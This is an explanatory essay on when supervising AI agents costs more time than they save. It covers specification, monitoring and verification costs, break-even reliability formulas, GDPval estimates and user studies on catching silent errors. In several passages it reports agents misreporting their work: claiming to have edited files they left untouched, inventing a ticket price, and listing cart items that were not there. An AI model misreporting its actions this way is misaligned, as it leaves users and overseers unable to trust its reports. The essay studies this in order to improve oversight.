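# When supervising an AI agent costs more than the agent saves

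## What it costs a person to work with an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or a code editor, without a person telling it each step. People use agents to write software, draft reports, update records and book trips. The person who hands over the task still has to explain it, monitor the agent, check the result and fix any mistakes. The coordination cost is all the human effort that working with an agent adds. If it exceeds the effort that the agent saves, the person would have done better without the agent, however good the output looks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who babysat most of an agent's actions and found that the job took several times longer than doing it alone.

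### One report, from instruction to repair

Suppose an analyst at a furniture chain owes her manager a report on the spring quarter's sales and hands it to an agent. She writes instructions that name the data files, then remembers that she also has to explain things her colleagues already know. The company counts a sale on delivery, and the comparison with last year has to leave out two stores that closed in May. While the agent runs for forty minutes, she turns to her email and checks on the agent twice, and each time she needs a moment to find her place again. When the report arrives with a confidently worded summary on top, she compares some totals with the source files and finds that the agent ignored returned goods. She asks for a correction and gets the right totals, but the agent has also redrawn a chart she had already checked, so she goes through the whole report again. She finds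 that one table is still wrong and fixes it by hand.

Her morning contains five separate costs, and there is a sixth that builds up over months.

The first is specifying the task, which means writing down what a competent colleague would take for granted. In *Agent Roles in Human Teams*, a 2003 workshop paper, Lewis, Sycara and Payne gave the example of asking for a cheap flight to Athens that leaves on a Tuesday. An agent can satisfy that request with a 14-hour layover in Memphis, another stop in Warsaw and an arrival on Thursday. A traveller who lists enough preferences to rule this out might as well have booked the flight herself. The same researchers ran an experiment in which participants planned routes across a map as military commanders. One group had an agent that drew the whole route. The agent had the terrain data, but participants had to mark every other consideration on the map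 as an area to avoid. Their routes were shorter than those of another group, who drew their own with a program that only pointed out violations. Even so, participants with the route-drawing agent often said they wished they could "just draw the route by hand".

Modern agents accept plain English, but guiding them is still difficult. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, about the coding agents they were using at work in July and August 2025. One developer gave the example of requesting a program for a trip from X to Y with a break at T. The agent writes code for those three points, when it should make the length of the break a setting. The developers did not always know in advance how much guidance an agent needed, or when the effort of guiding it would outweigh the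 benefit of using it.

Monitoring is watching an agent while it works, so as to step in if needed. It can be continuous, periodic or triggered by an event (*Intelligent AI Delegation*, 2026). The developers in the interviews rarely did it. Some glanced at the log, and some took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because the developers split their work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. It is unclear whether so little monitoring would be enough for a job that runs for hours. When one developer stepped in to give better instructions to an agent that had gone off course, the agent did not recover, and the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over.

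Verification means checking whether an agent's output is correct and fit for use. It differs from monitoring because a run can look orderly throughout and still produce a wrong result. The developers talked about verification more than any other part of supervision. Reading an agent's code took them longer than reading their own, and one compared it to reading somebody else's handwriting. Another spent quite a while working out the code to make a change about as small as adjusting a font size.

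Correcting an agent's work can mean anything from asking for a fix to redoing the work. The effort is easy to underestimate because each fix requires another round of checking. The agent may have changed other places too, so the developers felt they had to review everything again. People also seem to discount repair work once they are used to it. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced agent users in July and August 2026 about typical failures, how serious each one was and how they would respond. One participant had thrown away an agent's changes and redone the fix by hand, but rated the failure only slightly serious. A single answer proves little, but it is a reason to distrust users' own impressions of how much of their time an agent takes.

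Working with an agent also involves switching attention. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper on displays for voice assistants, summarises older research on interruptions. People finish interrupted work faster, but with more stress and effort, and after an alert they often take many minutes to return to what they were doing. The usual explanation is that a suspended goal fades from memory and has to be recalled. This may not describe waiting for an agent very well. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of short waits, suggests that users who run several agents divide their attention among them instead of leaving one task and returning to it; one participant described "skipping between conversations". If so, part of the burden is a slight, constant distraction that nobody would record as an interruption.

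The sixth cost is keeping the skill to judge the agent's work. The analyst noticed the missing returns because she has written such reports herself. A developer in the 2025 interviews had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to him a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another said that he usually had to trust the model when it used an unfamiliar library. Reviewing work without the skill to judge it takes as long as a skilled review and catches far fewer errors.

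### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of the problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), concerns industrial plants and cockpits. It starts with designers who consider the human operator unreliable and want to remove him. They can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator keeps the rest, usually the hardest part, and must now also monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

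She argued that automation weakens the abilities this duty requires. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new output level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sends the output swinging around the target. An operator who has only watched for a long time becomes more like the inexperienced one, and he has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and running it takes more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

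Monitoring is also difficult because a company installs the computer to make certain decisions better than the operator does, and then asks him whether those decisions are right. He cannot follow them in real time, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable. His attention also fades when the system hardly ever fails, which becomes a bigger problem as agents improve. Bainbridge mentions one study in which a system performed worse with computer help than without it. The operator still worked out each decision himself, and also had to check the computer's answers. She cites a conference talk and gives no figures, so the case shows only that computer help can make performance worse.

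*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites 2024 research that found the same ironies in generative AI, with knowledge workers moving from producing content to evaluating it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument directly to agents, and fear that long use weakens the critical thinking that supervision depends on. Theirs is a position paper, and they call the evidence on agents "emerging". They also identify one way in which the agent user is worse off than the plant operator. The analyst has to pursue her own goal while overseeing the agent, whereas the operator's job was to supervise.

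### Common ground and the price of cooperation

A second line of research began with cooperation between people. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extended a psychological account of conversation to relay races, surgery and road traffic. It defines joint activity as work in which the parties intend to work together and each party's actions depend on the other's. The partners must be able to predict each other's actions reasonably well, share the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions (common ground), and be able to redirect each other when conditions change. Meeting these requirements takes signals, confirmations and corrections that are not part of the task itself. Klein and colleagues call this overhead coordination costs.

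Common ground keeps the overhead small. When a relay runner coming up behind a teammate shouts "stick", the teammate knows to reach back for the baton. Without shared training, the runner would have to explain that while sprinting. Similarly, the analyst could have asked a colleague for "the usual spring report". An agent that has no access to the company's habits needs them in writing, and someone has to write them down and keep them up to date. Some of the developers in the 2025 interviews kept a file of standing instructions about their project for this reason. One of them called it the most important asset and was constantly improving it.

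People who work together also enter what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to support the coordination and repair misunderstandings. Each partner accepts some inconvenience to keep the other's effort bearable. Their example is a convoy of two cars, in which Alice knows the way and Bob follows her. Alice slows down, stays behind traffic she could have slipped around, and gives up a shorter but more complicated route. If either driver wants to drop out, that driver has to tell the other.

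When an agent continues on a wrong path without any signal, the person has to do all the work of catching the mistake. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that to prevent this, users should be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. They also argued that many existing systems performed adequately only because resourceful people made up for machines that were hard to work with. That effort is also part of coordination, and an organisation that looks only at whether the system works will miss it.

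### How agents differ from older automation

Unlike an industrial plant's control system, which has a fixed set of actions and a known target, an agent gets a loosely worded request and decides how to carry it out. Mittal and colleagues stress that the user therefore hands over discretion along with the work. Checking an agent's work also differs from checking an older AI system that produced a risk score, where the overseer had one output to judge. A report or a program often has no single correct version to compare it with, and Mitchell and colleagues add that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them.

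Agents also write fluent descriptions of their own work, and these can be false. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 passages that described a failure in how an agent had handled a task. About one in ten concerned an agent that misreported its own actions. In one, the agent reported that it had finished changing 15 files, but the user later discovered that one file was untouched. People post about what annoys them, and mostly about coding, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents misreport their actions. In the survey, which covered 23 kinds of failure, users expected the failures they rated as more serious to be harder to notice.

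Bainbridge observed that an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault so well that the operator doesn't notice it until it is out of control. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. But agents often make silent errors, which are mistakes that don't show in the output or in the agent's report.

### Less watching, more checking before and after

Much of the appeal of an agent is that nobody has to watch it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that this shifts the work of checking the agent without removing it, which they call the reduced-supervision paradox. Before the run, someone has to decide what the agent may touch and which actions need confirmation. During the run, the software around the agent has to keep records that would reveal a mistake. Afterwards, someone has to validate the result and undo whatever the agent should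 not have done.

The paper's own data support the claim only indirectly. They come from an audit of 63 public documents about agent systems, most of them research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described records of the agent's actions. Only 6 made clear where the checkpoints were, meaning planned stops where a person can check a running agent's work, and only 4 described a checker that was clearly independent of the agent. One person did most of the classification, and a system may have controls that its public documents omit. The audit also didn't measure anyone's working time. The 2025 interviews support the claim better. Developers who hardly watched their agents spent a good deal of effort before and after the run. They wrote rules, drafted plans with the agent and split up tasks beforehand, partly to have less to review and repair later.

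Work done before the run can be reused, since a good instruction file serves every later task. Work done after the run tends to take more effort than the watching it replaces, because a person who did not follow the run has to reconstruct how the result came about. Shi and DiFranzo point out that she may have little to reconstruct it from. The agent's summary compresses many steps into a few lines, and the same system may have written both the explanation and the check meant to confirm it.

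Some checks have to happen before the agent acts, because reviewing a payment after the money has left, or a message after the customer has read it, only documents the mistake. But people who are asked to approve every step tire of the requests and begin to approve them without checking. Shi and DiFranzo propose concentrating human attention just before actions that are hard to reverse, where the agent's uncertainty is high, and where the action affects people who never asked for it. The analyst still has to write instructions and read a report, and whether the agent saves her more work than it adds depends above all on how often the report is acceptable when it arrives.

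## When handing a task to an agent saves time

An agent's reliability is the probability that its output on a given kind of task is acceptable. How high it has to be depends on a few quantities that the analyst could estimate for any task she does regularly. The calculation below is an illustration with invented numbers, and it counts everything in minutes of her time:

- h, the time to do the task alone
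- s, the time to specify it for the agent
- v, the time to verify the output
- r, the time to repair an output in which she has found an error
- p, the agent's reliability
- d, the chance that her check catches an error if there is one
- L, the cost of an error she misses, converted into minutes

### The break-even reliability

The analyst spends s + v whatever happens. With probability p the output is acceptable and she is done. Otherwise it contains an error, which she either catches and repairs at a cost of r, or misses at a cost of L. An error therefore costs her d·r + (1 − d)·L on average, and handing over the task pays when

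s + v + (1 − p)[d·r + (1 − d)·L] < h

Solving for p gives the break-even reliability, above which using the agent costs less than doing the task without it:

p > 1 − (h − s − v) / [d·r + (1 − d)·L]

The fraction divides the time she saves when the agent gets the task right by the time she loses when it makes an error. Delegating the task saves her time as long as the agent's error rate is below that fraction.

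Suppose a report takes someone 60 minutes to write by hand, while giving it to an agent takes 5 minutes to specify and 15 to check. They catch every error, and a bad report means starting over by hand, which takes another 60 minutes. A good report saves 40 minutes and a bad one loses 20, so the agent saves time on average if it is right more than a third of the time. An agent that gets half its reports wrong still saves an average of ten minutes per report.

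If she has to trace each total back to its source file, the check takes 40 minutes, so a good report saves only 15 minutes and the break-even reliability rises to 0.75.

Suppose the earlier 15-minute check catches only 80% of errors, and a missed error takes 600 minutes to fix because the company orders stock based on the wrong figures and several people have to undo it. Each error then adds 168 minutes of work on average, of which 120 come from the errors she misses. The agent has to be right about 76% of the time to save time. A check that caught 90% of errors in the same 15 minutes would lower this to about 65%.

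When s + v reaches h, even a perfect agent saves her no time if she checks everything. This is usually the case with very small tasks, like the developer's change in the 2025 interviews that was about as small as adjusting a font size.

### When checking stops paying

She could also skip the check. Her expected cost is then s + (1 − p)·L, since she misses every error. Subtracting the cost with a check from the cost without one shows that checking pays only while

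(1 − p)·d·(L − r) > v

A check saves time only if the agent has made an error and she catches it. She then repairs the error instead of missing it, which saves L − r. In the last example, the expected saving on the left side is 432 minutes times the error rate, which falls below the 15 minutes of checking once p exceeds about 0.965. If a missed error lost her ten times as much time, checking would be worthwhile until p reached about 0.997.

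So in this example she should write the report herself if the agent's reliability is below 0.76, delegate and check the result if it is between 0.76 and 0.965, and delegate without a routine check if it is higher. At a reliability of 0.9, delegating with a check takes her 37 minutes on average. Delegating without one takes 65, which is longer than writing the report herself.

The middle range can also disappear. If the check took 55 minutes, delegating with a check would never save time, but delegating without one would save time from about 0.91 upwards. As the agent improved, she would go straight from writing every report herself to delegating them all without checking.

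*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a more general version of this model. The worker chooses how much effort to put into checking, and more effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. This is more realistic than a fixed v and d, because a quick glance and a full audit differ in both. The worker can also fail when working alone. The paper assumes that a worker who finds an error redoes the whole task without using the AI's output, so r equals h, although letting the worker keep part of the output changes little. It finds the same three regimes (manual work, delegation with checking and delegation without it) and proves that the best choice jumps between them, so a tiny difference in a worker's skill at checking can decide whether she checks carefully or not at all.

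Huang and colleagues also separate the worker's interests from the employer's. Suppose a missed error takes up 600 minutes of the company's time, but only 200 of those are the analyst's. At a reliability of 0.9, she loses an average of 25 minutes if she skips the check and 29 if she does it, so she skips it. The company then loses an average of 65 minutes, and it would be better off if she had never used the agent. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation, and it can happen even when the worker is neither lazy nor too trusting of the agent.

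To show how to estimate the model's quantities from real data, Huang and colleagues used one clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray readings. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the expert labels on all 14 conditions. On 38 cases, the clinician alone was right 44.7% of the time, the AI alone 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI 39.5%. The clinician spent about a third less time per case with the AI than without it. Under the model, these figures imply that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors and that checking took up most of the time. But the gap between 36.8% and 39.5% is a single case, so the 9% is close to a guess. It is also doubtful that a clinician who looks at an X-ray next to an AI's prediction has delegated anything. The example is still a useful warning that a slow check can catch very few errors (a very low d).

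### Comparing the agent with something else

The break-even formula compares an agent with a person working alone. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, a mathematical account of why people adopt AI tools, compare it with a chat assistant. In their model the expected cost of a task has three parts: time, including oversight; the cost of failures; and friction, which comes from switching between applications and from notifications. The agent is the better choice if

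agent's reliability ≥ chat assistant's reliability + (extra time and friction) / (average cost of a failure)

The right-hand side is called the agency threshold. If the agent adds no time or friction, it only has to be as reliable as the chat assistant to be worth using, and if it reduces either, it can be somewhat less reliable.

When the agent does add time or friction, more damaging failures lower this threshold, whereas they raise the one in the break-even formula. They lower it here because the chat assistant fails too, so a more reliable agent prevents some of those failures. The formula assumes that the analyst never makes a mistake when working alone, which biases it against the agent. If one in fifty of her own reports contained an unnoticed error that also wasted 600 minutes, both h and r would rise by 12 minutes, and the break-even reliability in the third example would fall from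 0.76 to 0.71.

Alpay and Alpay's only comparison of an agent with a chat assistant is a simulation. With the averages they chose, the chat assistant succeeds 60% of the time and the agent 80%, but the agent still isn't worth using, because its extra time and friction raise the success rate it needs to about 100%. Since they made up the inputs, the result illustrates the arithmetic but isn't evidence about real agents. Their model also has no separate term for catching errors, so people can't use it to decide when to stop checking.

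Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) make a third comparison in *Position*, a paper on AI agents in scientific teams. They define the utility of a team of people and agents as its collaboration advantage minus its collaboration disadvantage. The advantage is how much better the team performs than its best single member. The disadvantage is the burden of communicating and coordinating, including the text the agent has to process and the mental load on the scientists. They call this a toy model, and it contains no numbers.

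Emami and colleagues reach a different conclusion from the break-even formula about work that a computer can check automatically. In the formula, automatic checking makes v tiny, which is a strong reason to delegate. Emami and colleagues list such work among the cases where the disadvantage of teaming a person with an agent is likely to outweigh the advantage. Both can be right, because if the agent can do the task and a program can confirm the result, the agent is the best single member of the team, and a person who joins in adds effort but no benefit. The team is more promising for open-ended research whose results are a matter of expert judgement, where an experienced scientist can quickly tell whether a draft is any good.

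A small experiment in the paper happens to isolate the disadvantage of asking questions. An agent running on GPT-5-mini did ten research tasks twice, once unable to ask questions and once instructed to ask before every action. It asked 92 questions in the second run, and its average score fell from 0.39 to 0.24. Every reply was an automatic message telling it to continue, so asking could not help. With only ten tasks, the size of the drop is uncertain.

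Emami and colleagues also suggest two ways to estimate the disadvantage without timing anyone. The first is to have a language model judge how concise and actionable the agent's questions are and how long-winded its output is. The second is to measure how much a person changed the agent's draft before finishing it. The second method would miss most of the analyst's work. If she spends 40 minutes confirming that a report is correct, the measure is zero because she changed nothing.

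### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the time the agent takes to run, which is reasonable if the analyst has other work to do meanwhile. In the previous section her agent ran for forty minutes, and waiting for it would have used up the entire saving from a good report. If she works on something else, she has to switch attention, which the formula also leaves out. Alpay and Alpay report data from 850 users over 12 weeks, in which people switched between applications 8.3 times an hour when the AI tool was a separate program and 2.8 times when it was deeply built into the software they already used. How closely a tool is integrated can therefore affect whether handing it a task saves time, even if its reliability stays the same.

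This model also treats an output as either acceptable or not, so it does not account for better work. Emami and colleagues describe a physicist who used GPT-5 to model how burning spreads in nuclear fusion. The physicist considered the main result to be a theoretical explanation of the simulations, not the time saved. An agent that takes as long as working alone can be worth using if the result is better. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists subjectivity, meaning how far success is a matter of preference, among the traits to consider when deciding whether to delegate. For subjective work, p depends on who judges the output.

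People also give agents tasks they would never have done themselves. Emami and colleagues mention a complexity theorist who used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem that had gone unpublished for lack of time. Nobody was going to spend the hours needed to write that paper by hand, so they don't count as saved. The time spent using the agent should instead be compared with what the result is worth. Suppose the analyst asks for an extra report only because the agent makes it easy, and the report is worth 15 minutes of her time. The formula shows a saving of up to 40 minutes, but she has spent at least 20 minutes on something worth 15. For this reason, *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) warns that large gains in speed on the tasks people do with AI need not produce equally large gains in value.

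The formula uses averages, so it doesn't account for errors that occur together. If nobody has told the agent about returned goods, it will get every report wrong in the same way until someone notices, and asking it to try again will not help. The errors that are hardest to catch may also do the most damage. A wrong but plausible total is harder to notice and fix than a missing chart. If she catches 80% of errors but misses most of the damaging ones, an average L will be too low and she will stop checking too early.

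Finally, the analyst has to estimate p. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* uses the word reliability only for performance over repeated attempts under fixed conditions, not for one success on a benchmark, and few users have made enough comparable attempts to know it. Mistakes about p can waste a lot of time near the second threshold. If she believes the agent is right 97% of the time, she will skip the check. If it is actually right 85% of the time, each report takes her 95 minutes on average, and checking would have reduced that to 45. In Huang and colleagues' model, overestimating the AI likewise leads to more work that is worse than what people would have done without it. Underestimating it makes people do more by hand, so they lose some of the benefit but also avoid some of the harm.

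### OpenAI's estimate for professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to fill in the formula with data. OpenAI built this benchmark from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Experts with an average of 14 years of experience supplied tasks, each with a finished piece of work. Other experts from the same occupation then compared the human's version with a model's without being told which was which. This part of the analysis used 220 tasks.

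By their own account, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. The estimate assumes that an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, catches every error, and does the whole task by hand if the result is not good enough. In the notation above, h and r are both 404, v is 109 and s is zero. For p, Patwardhan and colleagues used the share of tasks on which the graders preferred the model's work to the human's. The table shows how many times faster this approach was than an expert working alone, so a number below 1 means it was slower.

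| Model | Win rate | Ignoring review | One try, then by hand | Trying until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the experts, but it saved an estimated 44 minutes out of 404 once the time to review and redo the work was included. Including review and redoing also reduced its cost advantage from 474 times cheaper to 1.18 times cheaper.

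The break-even reliability with these numbers is about 27%, which is the review time divided by the working time. GPT-4o was below it and the other three were above. The last column has the same break-even point, because an expert who keeps trying needs 1/p reviews on average. Repeated attempts therefore increase the time saved by a model above break-even and the time lost with a model below it. This assumes each attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think that is too pessimistic, since an expert would improve the instructions after a failure and get faster at reviewing. But a model that lacks a skill the task requires may fail every time.

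The estimate makes the models look better than they would in an office. The experts had already written complete instructions, and spending 44 minutes on writing them would cancel the time GPT-5 saves. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse, so reducing s also lowers p. The estimate also leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes. In a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost, experts rated about 3% of the failures as catastrophic, for example because the model insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis.

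Other features of the estimate make the models look worse. Work that loses to an expert with 14 years of experience can still be usable, and graders most often rated GPT-5's losses acceptable but subpar. Only about 29% of those ratings were bad or catastrophic. If an employer accepted everything else, GPT-5's reliability would be above 80% and the work would go roughly twice as fast. The estimate also assumes that human work never needs review or correction. And the graders were comparing several pieces of work, so checking one may take less than 109 minutes.

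The averages also combine tasks of different lengths. Delegating a long task can save more time because h is large, but the models' win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

These figures are now out of date. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, a newsletter article by a business school professor, repeated the calculation for GPT-5.2, which matched or beat the experts on 72% of tasks. Assuming seven hours of work and one hour of review, the professor found an average saving of about three hours. GDPval's original times of 404 minutes for the work and 109 for the review also give three hours, before any time for writing instructions. For a one-hour task that takes thirty minutes to check, the professor advises delegating only if the chance of success is very high. By the break-even formula, a 58% chance is enough to break even if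 the instructions take five minutes and the check catches every error.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 matched or beat the experts on 84.9% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 80.3%. Using the times from the 2025 estimate, an expert with GPT-5.5 would work about 2.4 times as fast as an expert alone. Part of the rise since GPT-5 comes from counting ties as successes, which the 2025 estimate did not do.

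More recent results are harder to put into the formula. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (July 2026) reports results on a successor test, GDPval-AA v2, which ranks models on the Elo scale used in chess. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a panel of three AI models does the judging, and a score of about 1,000 corresponds to the human experts' work. GPT-5.5 scored 1,494 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748. By the usual Elo formula, GPT-5.5 would beat the experts about 94% of the time, well above the 84.9% in OpenAI's earlier announcement, so an Elo score is a poor substitute for p. OpenAI's later announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists no GDPval result. It reports a score of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows, but calculating a saving also requires the times for doing and reviewing the same work.

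Better models alone would not save much more time on these tasks. If the expert still spends 109 minutes reviewing each result, even a model that is always right makes the work only 3.7 times as fast. Any further gain has to come from faster or fewer reviews, and it is unclear how much review times have changed since 2025. These savings are all calculated from separate measurements of people and models, whereas the evaluation group METR ran a trial that timed software developers working with and without AI.

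## Checking an agent's finished work

Some results take seconds to check, while others take as long to check as to produce. In experiments, people who checked an agent's work often missed its mistakes. OpenAI's GDPval estimate assumed that experts review a piece of work in about a quarter of the time it takes to do and that they catch every mistake, but neither assumption holds for tasks in general.

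### Why checking takes so long

An analyst who adds up the stores' sales herself knows which files she opened and which figures looked odd, but she learns little of this from reading an agent's report. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, reviews the research on this in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an essay on the Kansas Press Association's website. She cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies, which found that people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. Text that is easy to read also seems more credible, and agents write fluently even when they are wrong.

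A writer can usually tell when a draft is good enough, but a checker can't tell when she has checked enough, because she doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. If she finds nothing in fifteen minutes, the report may be correct, or she may have looked in the wrong places.

Further checks quickly lose their value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gets 80% of reports right and a 15-minute check catches 80% of errors. If the check finds nothing, the chance that the report still contains an error falls from 20% to about 4.8% (0.04 / 0.84). A second check of the same quality would lower it to about 1% if it also found nothing. If a missed error wastes 600 minutes and repairing a caught one takes 60, the second check saves about 21 minutes on average and a third only about 4. Each check takes 15 minutes, so she should stop after two. To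 work this out, she has to know how often the agent makes errors and how good her checks are. The checks also have to be independent. If she overlooked the missing returns because she never thought of returns, she will probably overlook them again.

Rare errors are especially hard to find. Feigh compares checking to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they easily conclude that a rare threat is absent. Even when people find a mistake, they are less likely to fix it the more work the fix requires, according to research that Feigh cites.

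### Results that are quick to confirm

Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes one multiplication. Some tasks people give to agents are also easier to check than to do. If an agent reports that a direct train leaves at nine and costs less than $40, the traveller can confirm it on the booking page. But if it reports that this is the cheapest way to make the trip, the traveller has to search all the other trains and buses again to be sure.

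A supervisor can easily confirm that something exists, because the agent can point to it, but confirming that the agent left nothing out means going through everything it should have covered. Many office tasks need this second check, such as summarizing all customer complaints or listing every contract that expires this year. The spring sales report needs it too, since its totals are right only if the agent included every store and deducted every return.

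Partial checks are often quick. The analyst can add up the stores' figures in a minute and see whether they match the company total. That would catch an arithmetic error but not the missing returns, because both the stores' figures and the total would leave them out.

### Reading the agent's steps

Most agents show a trace, a record of their planned steps and actions, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

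In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could watch, correct and restart the agent. They still got a wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and ten of twelve attempts to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetizer section. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent made up a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the wrong pizza order, the participant believed the trace, which listed three added items, but the cart contained only two.

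Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the researchers made three kinds of summary of GPT-4o's runs by hand and tested them in the second study. These were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a "specification", which listed what the answer had to satisfy and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks, and participants also spent longest on the specification. Participants' explanations of their judgments are more informative than these percentages. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong number from a page.

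For the third study, the researchers combined the specification and the full trace in a new interface and compared it with the standard one. Twelve new participants each judged eight tasks that GPT-5 had finished, four with each interface. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

| | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
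| Average time per task | 233 s | 221 s |
| Time when they correctly found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so with the new one they caught no more errors but rejected two fewer correct answers. With so few participants, most of these differences could be due to chance. Only the rise in confidence when people missed an error has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

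The checklist may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green check mark. Participants could also use the browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have evened out the results. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so people could catch fewer errors outside the laboratory.

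*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, defines verifiability as how closely people's verdicts on an agent's output agree with the truth. Verifiability in this sense can improve without people catching more errors. In the study, the new interface improved it slightly, but the share of errors that people caught, which the break-even formula needs, stayed at 13 out of 24, or 54%.

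### Running tests and missing the error

Programmers can run an agent's code as well as read it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent error, meaning that it passed the tests but violated a requirement. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

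Most participants checked the agent's work, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results (39%). The table shows how far they got.

| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent error | 71 |
| Did more than run the supplied tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
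| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two without such a targeted check. The largest group of failures came from generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code. In five tasks, participants had the evidence but didn't see what it meant.

One of the tasks resembles the analyst's report. The program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example didn't reveal this error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should then be zero. Participants fixed this error 75% of the time, but only 8% of the time in the hardest task. A single catch rate can therefore hide large differences between kinds of error.

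Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether an error remained. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 errors they didn't fix. In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent error and 4.12 when they hadn't. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 for the errors they fixed and 3.49 for those they didn't.

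Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the rest. Part of that difference is the time it took to make the correction, so it doesn't show that another five minutes of checking would have found the error. How participants spent the time seems to matter. They went without typing for 62% of the time when they succeeded and 43% when they failed. They may have been reading and thinking during those pauses.

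Participants fixed 28% of the silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, so they apparently chose better checks the second time, though practice may also have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of using agents did no better than the others.

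A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

The researchers planted the errors in short exercises, and one participant said he would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Developers working on code they already know might do better. But a real project is much larger than a single function, and nobody can tell its developers that a third of the tasks contain a hidden error.

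### When agents report work they did not do

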